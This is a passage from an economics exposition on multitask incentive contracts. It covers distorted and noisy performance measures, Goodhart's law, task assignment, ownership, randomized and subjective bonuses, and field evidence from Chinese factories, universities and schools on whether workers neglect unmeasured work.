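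The bottom row has the same angle and loss as the second, but its best α is only a tenth as large. The second activity is worthless to the principal in this row, yet it raises the measure three times as fast as real work does. If the principal paid the full value of real work, the agent would do three units of the worthless activity for every unit of t1, so the principal pays very little. Distortion therefore lowers the value of a contract in both rows, but it makes the best incentive weaker only when the measure includes something the principal does not want.

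If the second activity does even a little harm, the principal may do best to offer no bonus. Suppose each unit of it does a third as much harm as a unit of real work does good, so that f = (1, −1/3) while g is still (1, 3). Then f·g = 0, and a bonus of any size leads to harm that exactly cancels the benefit.

The size of α means little by itself because it depends on the units of measurement. If the principal records the same output in half-units, every entry of g doubles and α halves, while effort and surplus stay the same.

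### Distortion against noise

When the measure is noisy, the share of the first-best surplus becomes

cos²θ × |g|²/(|g|² + rσ²).

*Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) separates the two losses this way. The cosine term gives the loss from distortion, and the other term gives the loss from risk. A principal may have to accept more of one to reduce the other.

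Let f = (1, 3) again. Paying for an exact count of t1 captures a tenth of the first-best surplus. A measure of overall results with g = (1, 3) has no distortion, but it may depend heavily on luck, and if rσ² = 90 it also captures a tenth. If rσ² is lower, the principal should pay for overall results. If it is higher, she should pay for the narrow count, even though this leads the agent to ignore most of what she wants. Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues (2004) suggest in *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* that distortion may arise or worsen because firms choose narrow measures to reduce risk.

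Removing noise from a performance measure can also add distortion. Holmström showed in 1979 that, with a single task, a new signal improves the contract whenever it helps to separate the agent's effort from luck. By that reasoning, an oil company should remove the effect of the oil price from its executives' pay, since they do not control the price. But Holmström advises against removing it entirely, because executives decide how much to invest, and pay that ignores the price would distort those decisions. He also warns that paying colleagues according to how they compare with one another discourages them from helping each other, even though it filters out luck that affects them all.

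### When the angle misleads

The cosine formula assumes that every task is equally hard and that effort on one does not affect how hard another is. Budde gives an example where the second assumption fails. The principal values only t1, but the measure responds equally to t1 and t2, so the angle is 45 degrees and the formula predicts a share of half. The true share is three quarters, because the tasks are complements and some effort on t2 is useful for making t1 easier. Even in the first best, the agent does half as much t2 as t1.

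Budde then compares this measure with one that responds only to t1 and has the same signal-to-noise ratio, |g|²/σ². The undistorted measure produces more surplus when the agent is only slightly risk-averse, but the distorted measure does better once r exceeds 2. A bonus based on the distorted measure also encourages t2, which makes t1 easier for the agent, so the principal gets more work from the same amount of risk.

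Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics*, proves that among measures with the same signal-to-noise ratio, an undistorted one is guaranteed to be best only if all tasks are equally difficult and do not interact. Suppose that f = (1, 1), that the agent's cost is ½t1² + 2t2², so that t2 is four times as hard, and that rσ² = 2. A measure with g = (1, 1) gives a surplus of 0.24. A measure with g = (1.41, 0), which has the same signal-to-noise ratio but omits t2, gives 0.25, because the harder task yields so little effort for a given reward that paying for it is not worth the risk.

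The objection applies only when the measure is noisy. With an exact measure, aligning g with f produces the first best however hard the tasks are. But nearly all real measures are noisy, so an employer needs to know how hard each task is as well as what it is worth. Thiele (2007), in *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations*, adds that difficulty differs from one worker to the next, and concludes that two people in identical jobs may need different contracts.

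### What a second measure adds

With two measures, the agent's effort is α1g1 + α2g2, so the principal can get any mix of work that is a linear combination of g1 and g2. If there are two tasks and the vectors point in different directions, that includes every mix, and without noise she can reach the first best.

Suppose f = (1, 3) and the principal has two measures, a count of t1 with g1 = (1, 0) and total activity with g2 = (1, 1). The count alone captures a tenth of the first best, and total activity alone captures four fifths. Together they capture all of it if she pays 3 for each unit of total activity and charges 2 for each unit of t1. The count is useful despite its negative rate because it corrects the other measure. Like any charge on measured work, this fails if the agent can hide some of his t1 without lowering the total, and the principal then gets only four fifths.

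Each additional task needs an additional measure. If three tasks are equally valuable and exact measures cover only two, the principal gets two thirds of the first-best surplus, and the third task gets no effort. Thiele finds that a principal with enough suitable measures can combine them to restore the first-best mix, but will want exactly that combination only if it is also the least noisy.

A second measure helps a good deal even if it is noisy. Suppose f = (1, 3), the count of t1 is exact, and the measure of t2 has rσ² = 2. The best rates are then 1 for each task, and the share rises from a tenth to two fifths. Noise in the measure of t2 does not weaken the reward for t1, because paying for t1 takes no effort away from t2. If the two tasks were perfect substitutes, the noise would weaken the reward for t1 too.

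A distorted measure can be better than an accurate one if the agent already has other reasons to work. In *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006) find that distortion in the paid measure can raise total surplus when agents also work to impress future employers. Suppose that f = (1, 1) and that the agent already does one unit of t2 in hope of promotion. Paying 1 for each unit of t1 then achieves the first best. A measure with g = (1, 1) would match the principal's values exactly, but its bonus would reward t2 a second time, and it could achieve at most three quarters of the first-best surplus.

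Firms seem to use extra measures partly to correct the mix of work that the main measure rewards. Gibbs and colleagues surveyed managers in car dealerships about the measures behind their bonuses, asking whether each one was risky, encouraged short-term thinking, failed to encourage cooperation or invited manipulation. The largest bonus tended to be based on the measure with the best properties. Second and third bonuses mattered more when their measures encouraged cooperation better than the main one did. The managers were judging their own measures, and the results don't show that these pay arrangements made dealerships more profitable. Still, the pattern fits the theory's prediction, and few other data sets of the time recorded distortion at all.

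### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when a government uses them for control. People now use "Goodhart's law" for the broader claim that a measure tends to become less reliable once it becomes a target.

In the vector model, suppose that a teacher with diligence s does s units of tested work and s units of untested work. Her students' test result is s, and if each unit of work is worth 1, the value of her work is 2s. A school district that compares its teachers will find that each point on the test goes with two units of value. Suppose the district then pays teachers for points, and each responds by adding one unit of tested work and nothing else. Results and value each rise by 1, but the district expected value to rise by 2. The original relation held because diligence raised both kinds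 of work, while the bonus raises only tested work.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways that optimising a proxy can break its link with a goal. They consider both machine learning and public policy.

- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest. If real differences between teachers and random errors are equally large and normally distributed, a teacher who scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. This happens even if nobody changes their behaviour, and no choice of an inexact proxy avoids it. High scorers are still better than low scorers on average, so the proxy remains useful for choosing between them.
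- **Extremal.** The proxy tracked the goal in the range that people had observed, but the link fails outside it. An anemometer may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings would no longer predict storm damage.
- **Causal.** The person who acts on the proxy changes how it relates to the goal. Somebody who chooses a site for its wind speed and covers it with windmills will slow the wind.
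- **Adversarial.** Another party with goals of its own responds to the choice of proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant give the story of a reward for dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed them. They treat the story with some caution, as its history is doubtful.

The principal-agent problem belongs mainly in the adversarial group, since the principal sets the target and the agent does the optimising. But the word "adversarial" does not suit every case. A teacher who drops essay-writing because her pay depends on a test may wish the school well and be doing exactly what it pays her to do. An agent can also produce any of the other failures. The teachers' bonus leads to a causal failure, because it raises test results without raising the diligence that used to produce them.

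### Neglect, manipulation and failure at extremes

Writers on incentives often use "gaming" for several kinds of behaviour. Ederer and colleagues apply it to agents who move effort from hard-to-measure work to measured work, agents who exploit classification rules to look better without being better, and agents who shift the timing of their work to collect a temporarily high reward. The word fits the first behaviour less well than the other two, since an agent who puts all his effort into measured work may be doing that work honestly and well.

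Neglect means that valuable work goes undone because the measure doesn't capture it. The work it does capture is valuable and accurately measured. In the simplest case, f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0), so both tasks are equally valuable but only the first is measured.

An agent manipulates a measure by raising it through actions that do not benefit the principal. Gibbs and colleagues trace this definition to Feltham and Xie, who describe manipulation as the case where g includes actions that f does not, as in the bottom row of the table. According to Ederer and colleagues, some American law schools created make-work jobs for their own graduates to raise the employment figures used in a national ranking. In Holmström's example, strong but misaligned bonuses at Wells Fargo led some managers to sell phony accounts. A weaker bonus reduces manipulation, but in the vector model it reduces honest work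 in the same proportion. When g = (1, 3), the agent does three units of worthless activity for every unit of real work at any positive α.

Gibbs and colleagues also describe a subtler kind of manipulation, which Baker's 1992 model covers, in which the agent uses what he learns after signing the contract. For example, a salesperson might sign customers she knows will cancel. Her contract does not forbid this, and the firm cannot tell in advance how many such customers she will meet.

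A proxy can fail at extremes even when there is only one task and no one cheats. Suppose that t hours of test practice a week raise a student's test result by t and her learning by t − t³/100. At one hour the two gains differ by only a hundredth, and a school that had seen only an hour or two of practice would find the test an excellent proxy. The gain in learning peaks at about 5.8 hours and falls back to zero at ten, while the test result keeps rising. The linear model cannot produce this, because f and g don't change with effort. A weak incentive works well here, since two hours of practice still raise learning by 1.92.

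A rise in test results could come from any of these, and the results alone would not show which. To find neglect, a school would have to look at skills the test leaves out. Manipulation would show up in the answer sheets, or in a second test that teachers could not prepare for. To find out whether practice had gone beyond what was useful, the school would need another way to check whether students had learned the tested material.

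## What can be done besides weakening the incentive?

A principal who cannot reward a task can still raise effort on it by making the competing work less attractive. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that she can do this by giving that work to someone else, changing who profits from it, or forbidding it.

### Dividing the work between two people

If a school could separate the teaching of basic skills from the teaching of higher-level thinking, it could assign them to different teachers at different times of day. It could then pay the basic-skills teachers a bonus for test scores without leading them to neglect higher-level thinking, which others would teach. Similarly, a factory could pay its machine operators by the piece without leading them to neglect maintenance if other workers maintained the machines.

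To find out which tasks should go to the same worker, Holmstrom and Milgrom imagine a principal with many small tasks and two identical workers. Each worker cares about his total hours but not how he divides them among tasks, and each task benefits equally from either worker's attention. Some tasks have noisier measures than others. The principal knows how much attention she wants for each task and looks for the cheapest way to get it, counting both the workers' effort and the risk in their pay.

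Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude in their Proposition 5 that two workers should never share responsibility for a task, meaning that only one worker's pay should depend on its measure. Suppose that two workers split two tasks evenly, and each earns α per unit on both. Each worker then bears the noise in both measures, which costs rα²σ² per worker and 2rα²σ² in total. If each worker takes one whole task instead, nobody's hours change, so α can stay the same. But each worker now bears the noise in only one measure, so the total cost of risk falls to rα²σ². Holmstrom and Milgrom believed this was the first formal derivation, from incentives alone, of the old management principle that one person should be responsible for each task.

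Which tasks a worker should get depends on his rate of pay. As in the contractor's case, a worker who can move his hours freely must earn the same for an hour on each task, and that rate must equal the cost to him of his last hour. A worker with longer hours therefore needs a higher rate on all his tasks, which makes his pay vary more with the noise in the measures. So, under Proposition 6, the hardest-to-measure tasks should go to the worker with shorter hours and a lower rate, and the easiest to the worker with longer hours.

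Proposition 7 proves that two identical workers should have different hours if some tasks are harder to measure than others. Suppose that the well-measured tasks need 1.2 units of attention and have noiseless measures, while the noisy tasks need 0.8 units. A worker who supplies h units bears a cost of ½h² and so needs an incentive rate of h. Each unit of noisy work at a rate of α adds a risk premium of ½α².

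If both workers supply one unit, their effort costs 1 and the risk costs 0.4, however they divide the tasks. If one worker takes all the noisy work and the other takes all the well-measured work, the effort costs 1.04 and the risk costs 0.26. This reduces the total from 1.4 to 1.3, the lowest of any division.

Unequal hours save money. When both workers put in the same hours, the last hour is equally tiring for each, so shifting a little work from one to the other adds almost nothing to the total cost of effort. Shifting it away from the worker with the noisy tasks lowers his rate, which reduces the risk premium at once. The other worker's rate goes up, but this adds no risk because his measures have no noise. The principal should therefore make the two jobs as different as possible in how easily she can measure them, and ask for more work from the person whose results she can measure.

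Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that this greatly oversimplifies how real jobs come about. Above all, a principal often cannot make one worker responsible for quantity and another for quality. A worker on piece rates can always work faster by taking less care, and nobody else can supply the care for him. Similarly, the homeowner in the earlier example cannot hire one contractor to finish on time and another to be courteous.

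When tasks are large, evening out the workload may matter more, which could reverse some of the results. The model also leaves out tasks that make each other easier. If planning a grammar lesson does half the planning for a writing lesson, a school that splits the lessons between two teachers pays for that planning twice. If the same luck affects the measures of two tasks, the principal has a further reason to split them, because comparing the workers filters out some of that luck. If good luck on one measure tends to come with bad luck on the other, one worker with both tasks bears less risk.

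### Changing who owns the asset

Many jobs include looking after something of uncertain value, such as a machine, a shop or the goodwill of customers. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 2, an agent divides his time between producing output, which the principal can measure with some error, and improving an asset, whose value nobody can measure while he works. They call him an employee if the principal owns the asset and an independent contractor if the agent does. Any change in the asset's value goes to its owner.

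Suppose that t1 hours on output are worth 2√t1 and t2 hours on the asset are worth 2√t2. The agent willingly works two hours in total, and his cost is ½(t1 + t2 − 2)². An employee on a fixed wage spends one hour on each activity if the principal asks him to, which gives a surplus of 4. With any bonus for output, he spends no time on the asset, and the surplus is at most 3.05. The best contract for an employee is therefore a fixed wage, as it was for the home remodeller.

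A contractor has the opposite problem. He keeps the gains in the asset's value, so without a reward for output he would spend all his time on the asset and produce nothing. The principal has to pay him for output to get him to do both. If she pays the full value of what he produces and takes her own gain as a fixed fee, he spends 1.42 hours on each activity, and the surplus is 4.41 before subtracting the cost of risk.

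Ownership is thus better for the principal and agent jointly if the risk costs less than about 0.41. The contractor bears the noise in both the output measure and the asset's value, so employment is better if either is noisy enough or if the agent is very risk-averse. It can therefore be right to use very different pay schemes for two people who do the same work.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a franchisee needs a strong reward for current sales because he also owns the long-term value of the business, while a bonus for sales could lead a salaried manager to neglect that value. They cite evidence from the 1980s and about 1990, when chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales and kept the remainder, while managers of otherwise very similar company-owned restaurants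 typically had no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. The terms of such contracts may have changed since.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also use studies of electronics firms by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein. Some of these firms sold through their own staff in one district and through independent representatives in another. Difficulty in measuring individual salespeople's sales was the best predictor of an in-house sales force. This fits the model if salespeople also build goodwill, but Holmstrom and Milgrom had to assume that they do.

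Transferring ownership works only if the agent can own what he might neglect, as when a manager buys the restaurant he runs. A teacher cannot buy a share in her students' later curiosity. A share in success may also need to change over time. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, studies an investor who cannot control whether an entrepreneur tries new approaches or persists with old ones, and finds that the investor should offer a larger share for early success than for later success, unless both are still learning how hard the problem is.

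### Restricting what else the agent may do

Some activities that compete with the principal's work, such as personal phone calls or a side business, benefit only the agent. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the principal can forbid such an activity but cannot limit how much time the agent spends on it. An office can enforce a ban on personal calls more easily than a rule limiting them to 2 percent of the day.

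The principal can also decide which private activities to allow. The agent spends time on a private activity until another hour of it is worth less to him than α, the reward for an hour of the principal's work. His total hours depend only on α, so every hour he spends on the activity is an hour less of the principal's work. The principal should allow the activity if the hours he would spend on it are worth more to him than they would be to her as work, because she can then pay him a lower salary.

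Suppose an hour of the principal's work is worth 1 to her. The first hour of personal calls is worth 1.5 to an employee, and further calls are worth nothing. A side business is worth 2 to him for the first hour, 0.6 for each of the next four hours and nothing after that. If α = 0.5, he will spend one hour on calls and five on the business. The principal should allow the calls, which are worth 1.5 and displace work worth 1. She should forbid the business, which is worth 4.4 and displaces work worth 5. The business is worth more than the calls for any given number of hours, but he would spend too long on it. If α rises to 0.7, he will stop after the first hour of the business, and the principal can allow it as well.

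Proposition 3 generalises the example: the stronger the agent's incentive in his main job, the more freedom he should have. Proposition 4 then gives the best incentive. If an hour of the principal's work is worth p to her, it is

α = p/(1 + rσ²/R),

where R is the extra time the agent gives to her work for each unit increase in α. Noise in the measure lowers α, and a lower α means that the principal should forbid more. Freedom raises α in turn, because an agent with private activities has more time that he can move into work. Take p = 1 and rσ² = 2. An agent with R = 1 should have an α of 1/3. If a permitted private activity raises R to 2, the best α is ½.

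According to this theory, a salesperson on commission should have more freedom during working hours than an official on a fixed salary, and people who work from home should have more of their pay tied to performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure, even though the rules forbid some activities that the principal would allow in the first best. Holmstrom and Milgrom offer a second explanation for in-house sales forces. If a firm cannot tell how much a salesperson sells, it may employ her so that it can stop her from selling other manufacturers' products.

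Restrictions are less useful when both competing tasks are part of the job. A school can forbid a teacher from running a business in the afternoon, but not from preparing students for a test it wants them to pass.

### Hiding which task will pay

The coin-toss scheme described earlier, for a principal who does not know which task the agent finds easier, relies on the agent's aversion to risk. An agent who neglects a task will be poorer if the coin favours that task, and extra money is worth more to him when he is poorer. He therefore has a reason to put some effort into each task before the toss.

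Suppose the agent finds one task a fifth harder than the other, and the coin decides which task pays 1 per unit while the other pays nothing. He shifts effort to the harder task until extra money is worth 1.2 times as much to him when that task pays as when the other does, which offsets the extra difficulty. If his risk aversion r is 4, he does 0.23 units of the easier task and 0.19 of the harder one. If r is 1, he does 0.31 and 0.12. If r is 0.4 or less, he does only the easier task and accepts the risk that the coin picks the harder one.

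The scheme adds risk in two ways. The coin toss makes pay uncertain, but in the example this costs only about 0.001 when r = 4, because the agent balances his work to protect himself. The larger cost comes from noise in the measures, because pay depends on only one of them and their errors can no longer average out. If σ² = 0.02, the noise costs 0.04, about twice as much as under an open contract that gets the same total effort from an agent whose preferences the principal knows.

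The principal can reduce this cost by paying something for both tasks whichever way the coin falls, but the agent then has less reason to balance them. If the lower rate is more than about 83 percent of the higher one, he will do only the easier task.

Suppose the principal's benefit counts the smaller of the two efforts three times as heavily as the larger. With r = 4 and σ² = 0.02, the coin toss gives her 0.053 and the best open scheme gives her 0.045. That open scheme offers the agent a choice of two contracts. One type of agent then balances the two tasks, and the other does only the easier one. If she knew the agent's type, she could get 0.086. With five times as much noise, the best open scheme gives her 0.03. The coin toss would then lose money at rates of 1 and 0, and would give her only about 0.01 at the best rates.

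Ederer and colleagues prove that the random scheme wins in three circumstances, if the principal cares enough about balance:

- The agent only slightly prefers one task to the other.
- The agent is very risk-averse and the measures are very accurate.
- The errors in the two measures are almost perfectly correlated, or so small that there is little to gain from averaging them.

As these conditions approach their limits, the principal does almost as well as if she knew which task the agent found easier.

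In a 2014 version of the paper, Ederer and colleagues also let the principal choose between the two formulas after seeing the results, instead of tossing a coin in advance. She will pick the cheaper one, which puts the higher rate on the task with the lower result. The agent expects this, so he divides his work more evenly between the tasks, and the principal does at least as well as with a coin toss.

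Unpredictable monitoring is already used in random tax audits and in speed cameras that operate only some of the time, which encourage drivers to slow down a little everywhere. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood recommended more randomness in assessing English hospitals, which had learned to game a published list of precise performance indicators.

One objection is that all of these comparisons assume that pay is linear after the coin toss. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that if the principal could use any formula, however complicated, an open contract could give the agent the same incentives at a lower cost. They reply that such a contract would be hard to describe and understand. Someone who thinks the agent could cope with a complicated formula has less reason to favour secrecy.

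### Letting a supervisor judge

When a task has no measure, a supervisor may still notice that an employee is helpful or careful, even if she could never prove it in court. Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, combined piece rates with a bonus based on managers' views of each worker's cooperation, innovation and dependability. In a typical year the bonus was half of a worker's pay.

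Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, ask why an employer would keep a promise that no court can enforce. In their model, the worker's contribution in each period is worth either 1 or 0. Both sides can see which, and the employer promises a bonus b if it is 1. If she refuses to pay, she saves b once, but the worker never trusts her promises again. She will therefore pay only if b is no larger than the present value of the profit she would lose.

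Suppose that the worker can make his contribution with probability a at a cost of 3a², and that he could earn 0.02 per period elsewhere. Given a bonus b, he chooses a = b/6, and the first best requires a bonus of 1. With that bonus, the employer makes a profit of 0.063 per period. At an interest rate of 5 percent, her future profits are worth 1.27 today, which is more than the bonus, so she pays it. At 7 percent they are worth only 0.90, so she would rather keep the money, and the largest credible bonus is 0.89. At 10 percent, no bonus is credible.

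An employer who will not need the worker again loses no future profits by breaking a promise to pay a bonus. A homeowner who remodels once therefore cannot credibly promise a bonus for courtesy, but a property company that hires the same contractor every year might be able to.

The employer may also have a distorted objective measure of the kind George Baker studied in 1992. In this model, the effect of effort on the measure averages 1 but varies from day to day, and a larger variance means a worse measure. A bonus based on this measure and one based on subjective judgment can help or undermine each other.

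| Interest rate | Objective measure | Best subjective bonus | Profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 1 | 0.063 |
| 5% | Fairly good (variance 0.4) | 0 | 0.040 |
| 10% | None | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | Poor (variance 4) | 0.36 | 0.036 |

At 5 percent, the employer is worse off with a fairly good measure than with none. If she broke her promise to pay a subjective bonus, she could still earn 0.040 per period by paying the worker on the measure alone. She has so little to lose that the worker will not believe the promise, and they are left with only the measure. At 10 percent, the poor measure could not support a profitable job by itself, so an employer who broke her word could not fall back on it. But adding a small payment for measured work to the subjective bonus makes the relationship profitable enough for the worker to trust her.

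Employers can also use judgment to correct the measure. If a supervisor sees afterwards that a salesperson's results came too easily, she can reduce the payment for each sale. Baker and colleagues find that the employer should fix part of the rate in the contract, because the supervisor will be tempted to reduce it even when the results were honestly earned.

Baker and colleagues' main results still hold if the supervisor makes honest mistakes, but their analysis doesn't cover supervisors who favour some workers over others. Only field tests can show whether supervisors notice and reward the work that the measures miss.

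## Do people neglect what is not measured?

Testing the theory requires measuring work that, by assumption, the employer cannot measure. A firm's own records usually cover only the work it already monitors, and employees who know they are being watched may take care even if their pay does not depend on it. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, avoided these problems in Chinese factories by hiring inspectors without telling the workers about them.

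### Hidden inspectors in five factories

The experiment ran in nine sessions between 2009 and 2012 at five factories in Fujian, a province in southeast China. Its 126 workers packed wall clocks and GPS attachments, assembled alarm devices, or made parts for clock modules. Each worked alone, and the factory counted her output. It checked quality only by sampling at most 5 percent of the goods and kept no record of who had made which item, so a worker had little reason to fear that a mistake would be traced to her. The hired inspectors examined every item, in a separate room or when the workers were off duty, and recorded who had made it.

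Each session began with a few hours of ordinary work to set a baseline. Half of the workers, chosen at random, then received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, and the other half received a letter that only thanked them for their hard work. The groups switched in the next round. Workers had met the targets in only about 12 percent of their baseline hours. In one session, the average worker had been fitting 597 clock parts an hour, and the bonus paid 0.2 yuan for each part beyond 700. In another, the bonus averaged 25 yuan for workers who normally earned 60 to 65 yuan a day.

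Three of the factories paid a fixed hourly wage and the other two paid by the piece, and the bonus was added to either. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in a draft of the same paper, give averages for the 64 workers on a fixed wage and the 62 on piece rates. Because a single item could have several defects in some jobs, they count defects per 100 opportunities to make one.

| Base pay | Round | Units per hour | Defects per 100 opportunities | Share of hours in which the worker met the target |
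|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | Baseline | 67.8 | 1.904 | 8% |
| Fixed wage | Thanks only | 89.4 | 2.367 | 51% |
| Fixed wage | Bonus | 117.1 | 3.161 | 87% |
| Piece rate | Baseline | 568.1 | 0.132 | 15% |
| Piece rate | Thanks only | 575.5 | 0.123 | 23% |
| Piece rate | Bonus | 594.7 | 0.125 | 31% |

With the bonus, the fixed-wage workers produced 31 percent more per hour than with thanks alone and made a third more mistakes per opportunity. The piece-rate workers produced 3 percent more, and their defect rate hardly changed. These averages mix different products, but in their published analysis Hong and colleagues also find that workers traded quality for quantity, and that the loss of quality was statistically significant only for those on a fixed wage.

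The draft also contains a much larger figure, a 97 percent rise in the defect rate of fixed-wage workers, which is a difference in logarithms. About a quarter of the hours had no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so Hong and colleagues added one ten-millionth to every rate. An hour that goes from no defects to 1 in 100 then counts about as much as 17 hours in which the rate doubles. They report that their results do not depend on the size of the number they added, but the rise of a third in the raw rate is still a better guide to how much quality the factories lost.

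Whether the bonus was a mistake depends on what a defect costs. The bonus added about 28 items an hour for a fixed-wage worker and, if each item offers one chance to go wrong, about 1.6 defects. Before counting the cost of the bonus itself, the factory would lose only if a defect cost it as much as 17 good items. Some jobs offered more chances for mistakes. The alarm workers had to plug in a circuit, stick on a label, brush some parts, fold an instruction sheet and pack the box, and the inspectors counted a mistake at any step. If every job had five such steps, the break-even cost would fall to about 3.5 items. A badly folded leaflet costs less than that, but an alarm that fails in a customer's house may cost far more.

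The thank-you letter alone produced a Hawthorne effect, in which people work differently because someone is paying attention to them. It raised the output of fixed-wage workers by about 23 percent and that of piece-rate workers by about 1 percent, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The fixed-wage workers' defect rate did not rise detectably in the logarithmic analysis, and Hong and colleagues conclude that nothing in the jobs themselves forced quality down when speed went up. In their simple averages across all workers, however, defects rose from 0.9 per 100 opportunities at baseline to 1.2 with thanks alone, a statistically significant increase. Working faster may therefore reduce quality somewhat, whatever the reason for the speed.

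### Why the base wage matters

A worker on a fixed wage goes only as fast as she finds comfortable, while a worker on piece rates has already sped up until the pay for one more item just makes up for the extra effort. If each further increase in speed is harder than the last, the same bonus will speed up the piece-rate worker less and take less of her attention away from quality.

The quadratic examples used earlier do not have this property, because in them a given rise in α takes the same amount from t2 whatever the starting rate. Hong and colleagues therefore assume that marginal cost itself climbs at an increasing rate, and more sharply for quantity than for quality. Suppose that a worker's cost is

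C = ⅓t1³ + ½t2² + ½t1·t2 − 1.75t1 − 2t2,

where t1 is effort on quantity and t2 is effort on quality. On a fixed wage she chooses t1 = 1 and t2 = 1.5. A bonus of 1 per unit of t1 moves her to 1.45 and 1.27, so quality loses 0.23. If she already earns a piece rate of 2.75, she starts at t1 = 2 and t2 = 1, and the same bonus moves her to 2.25 and 0.875. She gives up only 0.125 of t2, but she was giving less of it to begin with.

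By this reasoning, a bonus may not lower the quality of piece-rate workers' output because quality already fell when their factory adopted piece rates. The Chinese data cannot show whether this happened. The piece-rate workers made far fewer mistakes than the others, but they did different jobs. The piece-rate workers all made clock components, at hundreds of items an hour and with about one defect in 800 opportunities, so their quality had little room to rise or fall.

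This difference in jobs also weakens the comparison between the two kinds of base pay. The researchers assigned the bonus at random, but the factories had chosen the base pay to suit their main products. Hong and colleagues chose minor jobs that needed little training, so that workers would not have sorted themselves by pay scheme. They also argue that how closely a factory inspects a task does not depend on how it pays its workers. But they accept that years under one scheme or the other may have shaped workers differently.

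The form of the bonus may explain part of the result too. It paid nothing below the target, and Hong and colleagues derive their predictions for a worker who expects to beat it. The piece-rate workers missed their targets in about 70 percent of their bonus hours, although those targets were 15 to 23 percent above normal output, compared with 23 to 38 percent for the fixed-wage workers. Many of them may have realized they would miss the target and worked as before. That would fit the view that they were already close to their limits, but it would also mean that they had a weaker incentive than the fixed-wage workers. A bonus that paid from the first unit might have reduced quality somewhat in both groups.

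The experiment also offered the bonus for only one day, and workers probably saw it as a one-time chance. The effect on output did not fade between the first and second halves of that day. But if a factory kept such a bonus for a year, workers might tire, customers might return faulty goods, or managers might start to check more carefully.

### Professors who stay and professors who leave

In *Multi-Task Agents and Incentives*, De Philippis (2021) studied a university that gave its professors stronger incentives to do research. This was a natural experiment, a change the researcher did not arrange but could use as if it were an experiment. The professors moved effort from teaching to research, as Kerr had predicted. Over a longer period, an incentive also affects who does the job.

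The stricter requirements also led weaker researchers to leave. De Philippis finds that research ability and teaching ability tend to go together, so those who left were also weaker teachers on average. Their departure raised the average quality of teaching, but the shift of effort lowered it, and the net effect is ambiguous.

Suppose that 100 professors have an average teaching rating of 7 out of 10. Ten of them, who average 5, leave, and the other 90 average 7.22. If those 90 then neglect teaching and each one's rating falls by 0.2, the average is 7.02. A dean who looked only at the university's average would conclude that research incentives had not harmed teaching, even though every professor who stayed was teaching worse.

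A three-day experiment cannot show this kind of sorting, and a comparison of yearly averages cannot separate it from changes in effort. Sorting could also have hidden a loss of quality at the auto glass company that Edward Lazear studied, if the more productive workers the company attracted were also more careful. But if the best researchers were poor teachers, stronger research incentives would damage teaching both by drawing effort away from it and by attracting worse teachers.

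### Test scores again

Some of the most direct tests come from the dispute over teachers' pay, and not all of them support the critics of bonuses. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in Kenya and India in which performance pay raised students' results on the rewarded measures without harming their results on the unrewarded ones. In India, students also did better in subjects for which their teachers earned no bonus. One would expect this if the tasks were complements, for instance because a child who reads better also learns more science.

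The Kenyan experiment is less reassuring given how the teachers raised the scores. Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer, who ran it, found that teachers held more test-preparation sessions but did not come to school more often or set more homework. The students' gains did not last after the programme ended. The neglected task was lasting learning, which a comparison of one year's results cannot show.

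Some teachers respond by cheating. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched for suspicious answer patterns in Chicago's schools and found that cheating by teachers and administrators responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. Teachers can alter answer sheets after the exam without taking time from essays, so this evidence does not show whether bonuses crowd out the rest of teaching.

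Fryer and Holden (2012), in *Multitasking, Learning, and Incentives*, ran an experiment in fifty public schools in Houston that gave financial incentives to students, parents and teachers. Their model includes a way for a reward to backfire that does not appear in the models discussed so far. Nobody knows in advance how well effort turns into results, and the agent finds out by trying. If he learns that he is less able than he thought, he may end up working less than he would have without the reward.

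Suppose that a student values each topic he masters at 1, believes that he masters one topic per hour of study, and has a disutility of ½t² from studying for t hours. He studies for 1 hour. A prize of 0.5 per topic raises this to 1.5 hours, and from the extra study he learns that he masters only half a topic per hour. He then studies for 0.75 hours while the prize lasts and 0.5 hours after it ends. The example assumes that he would not have learned his true rate without the prize.

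Hong and colleagues report that the Houston incentives harmed unrewarded work among low-achieving students but not among high-achieving ones. A possible reason, from Fryer and Holden's model, is that weaker students are more likely to be disappointed by what their effort achieves. Hong and colleagues question whether a strict principal-agent model applies to students, because studying benefits the students themselves. The multitask theory can still apply, because it allows for agents who do some of the work for their own sake, but the benefit students get from studying makes them a poor guide to how factory workers will behave.

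### When the rewarded work does not respond

In a 2010 paper, Kathleen Mullen, Richard Frank and Meredith Rosenthal studied payment for performance among American medical providers. According to Hong and colleagues, the paper found no noticeable effect on either the rewarded or the unrewarded aspects of care.

This result is consistent with the multitask theory. In the model, a bonus for t1 affects t2 only by increasing t1, so a bonus that does not change t1 should not change t2 either, however strongly the two compete. The finding will disappoint anyone who hoped bonuses would improve care, and it leaves open whether a stronger bonus would have harmed the care it did not cover.

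The evidence from piece-rate workers in Fujian has the same problem, though less severely. Their output rose by only about 4 percent, so quality would have fallen noticeably only if the tasks competed very strongly for the workers' effort. A test of whether people neglect unmeasured work is informative only if the reward first changes the measured work.

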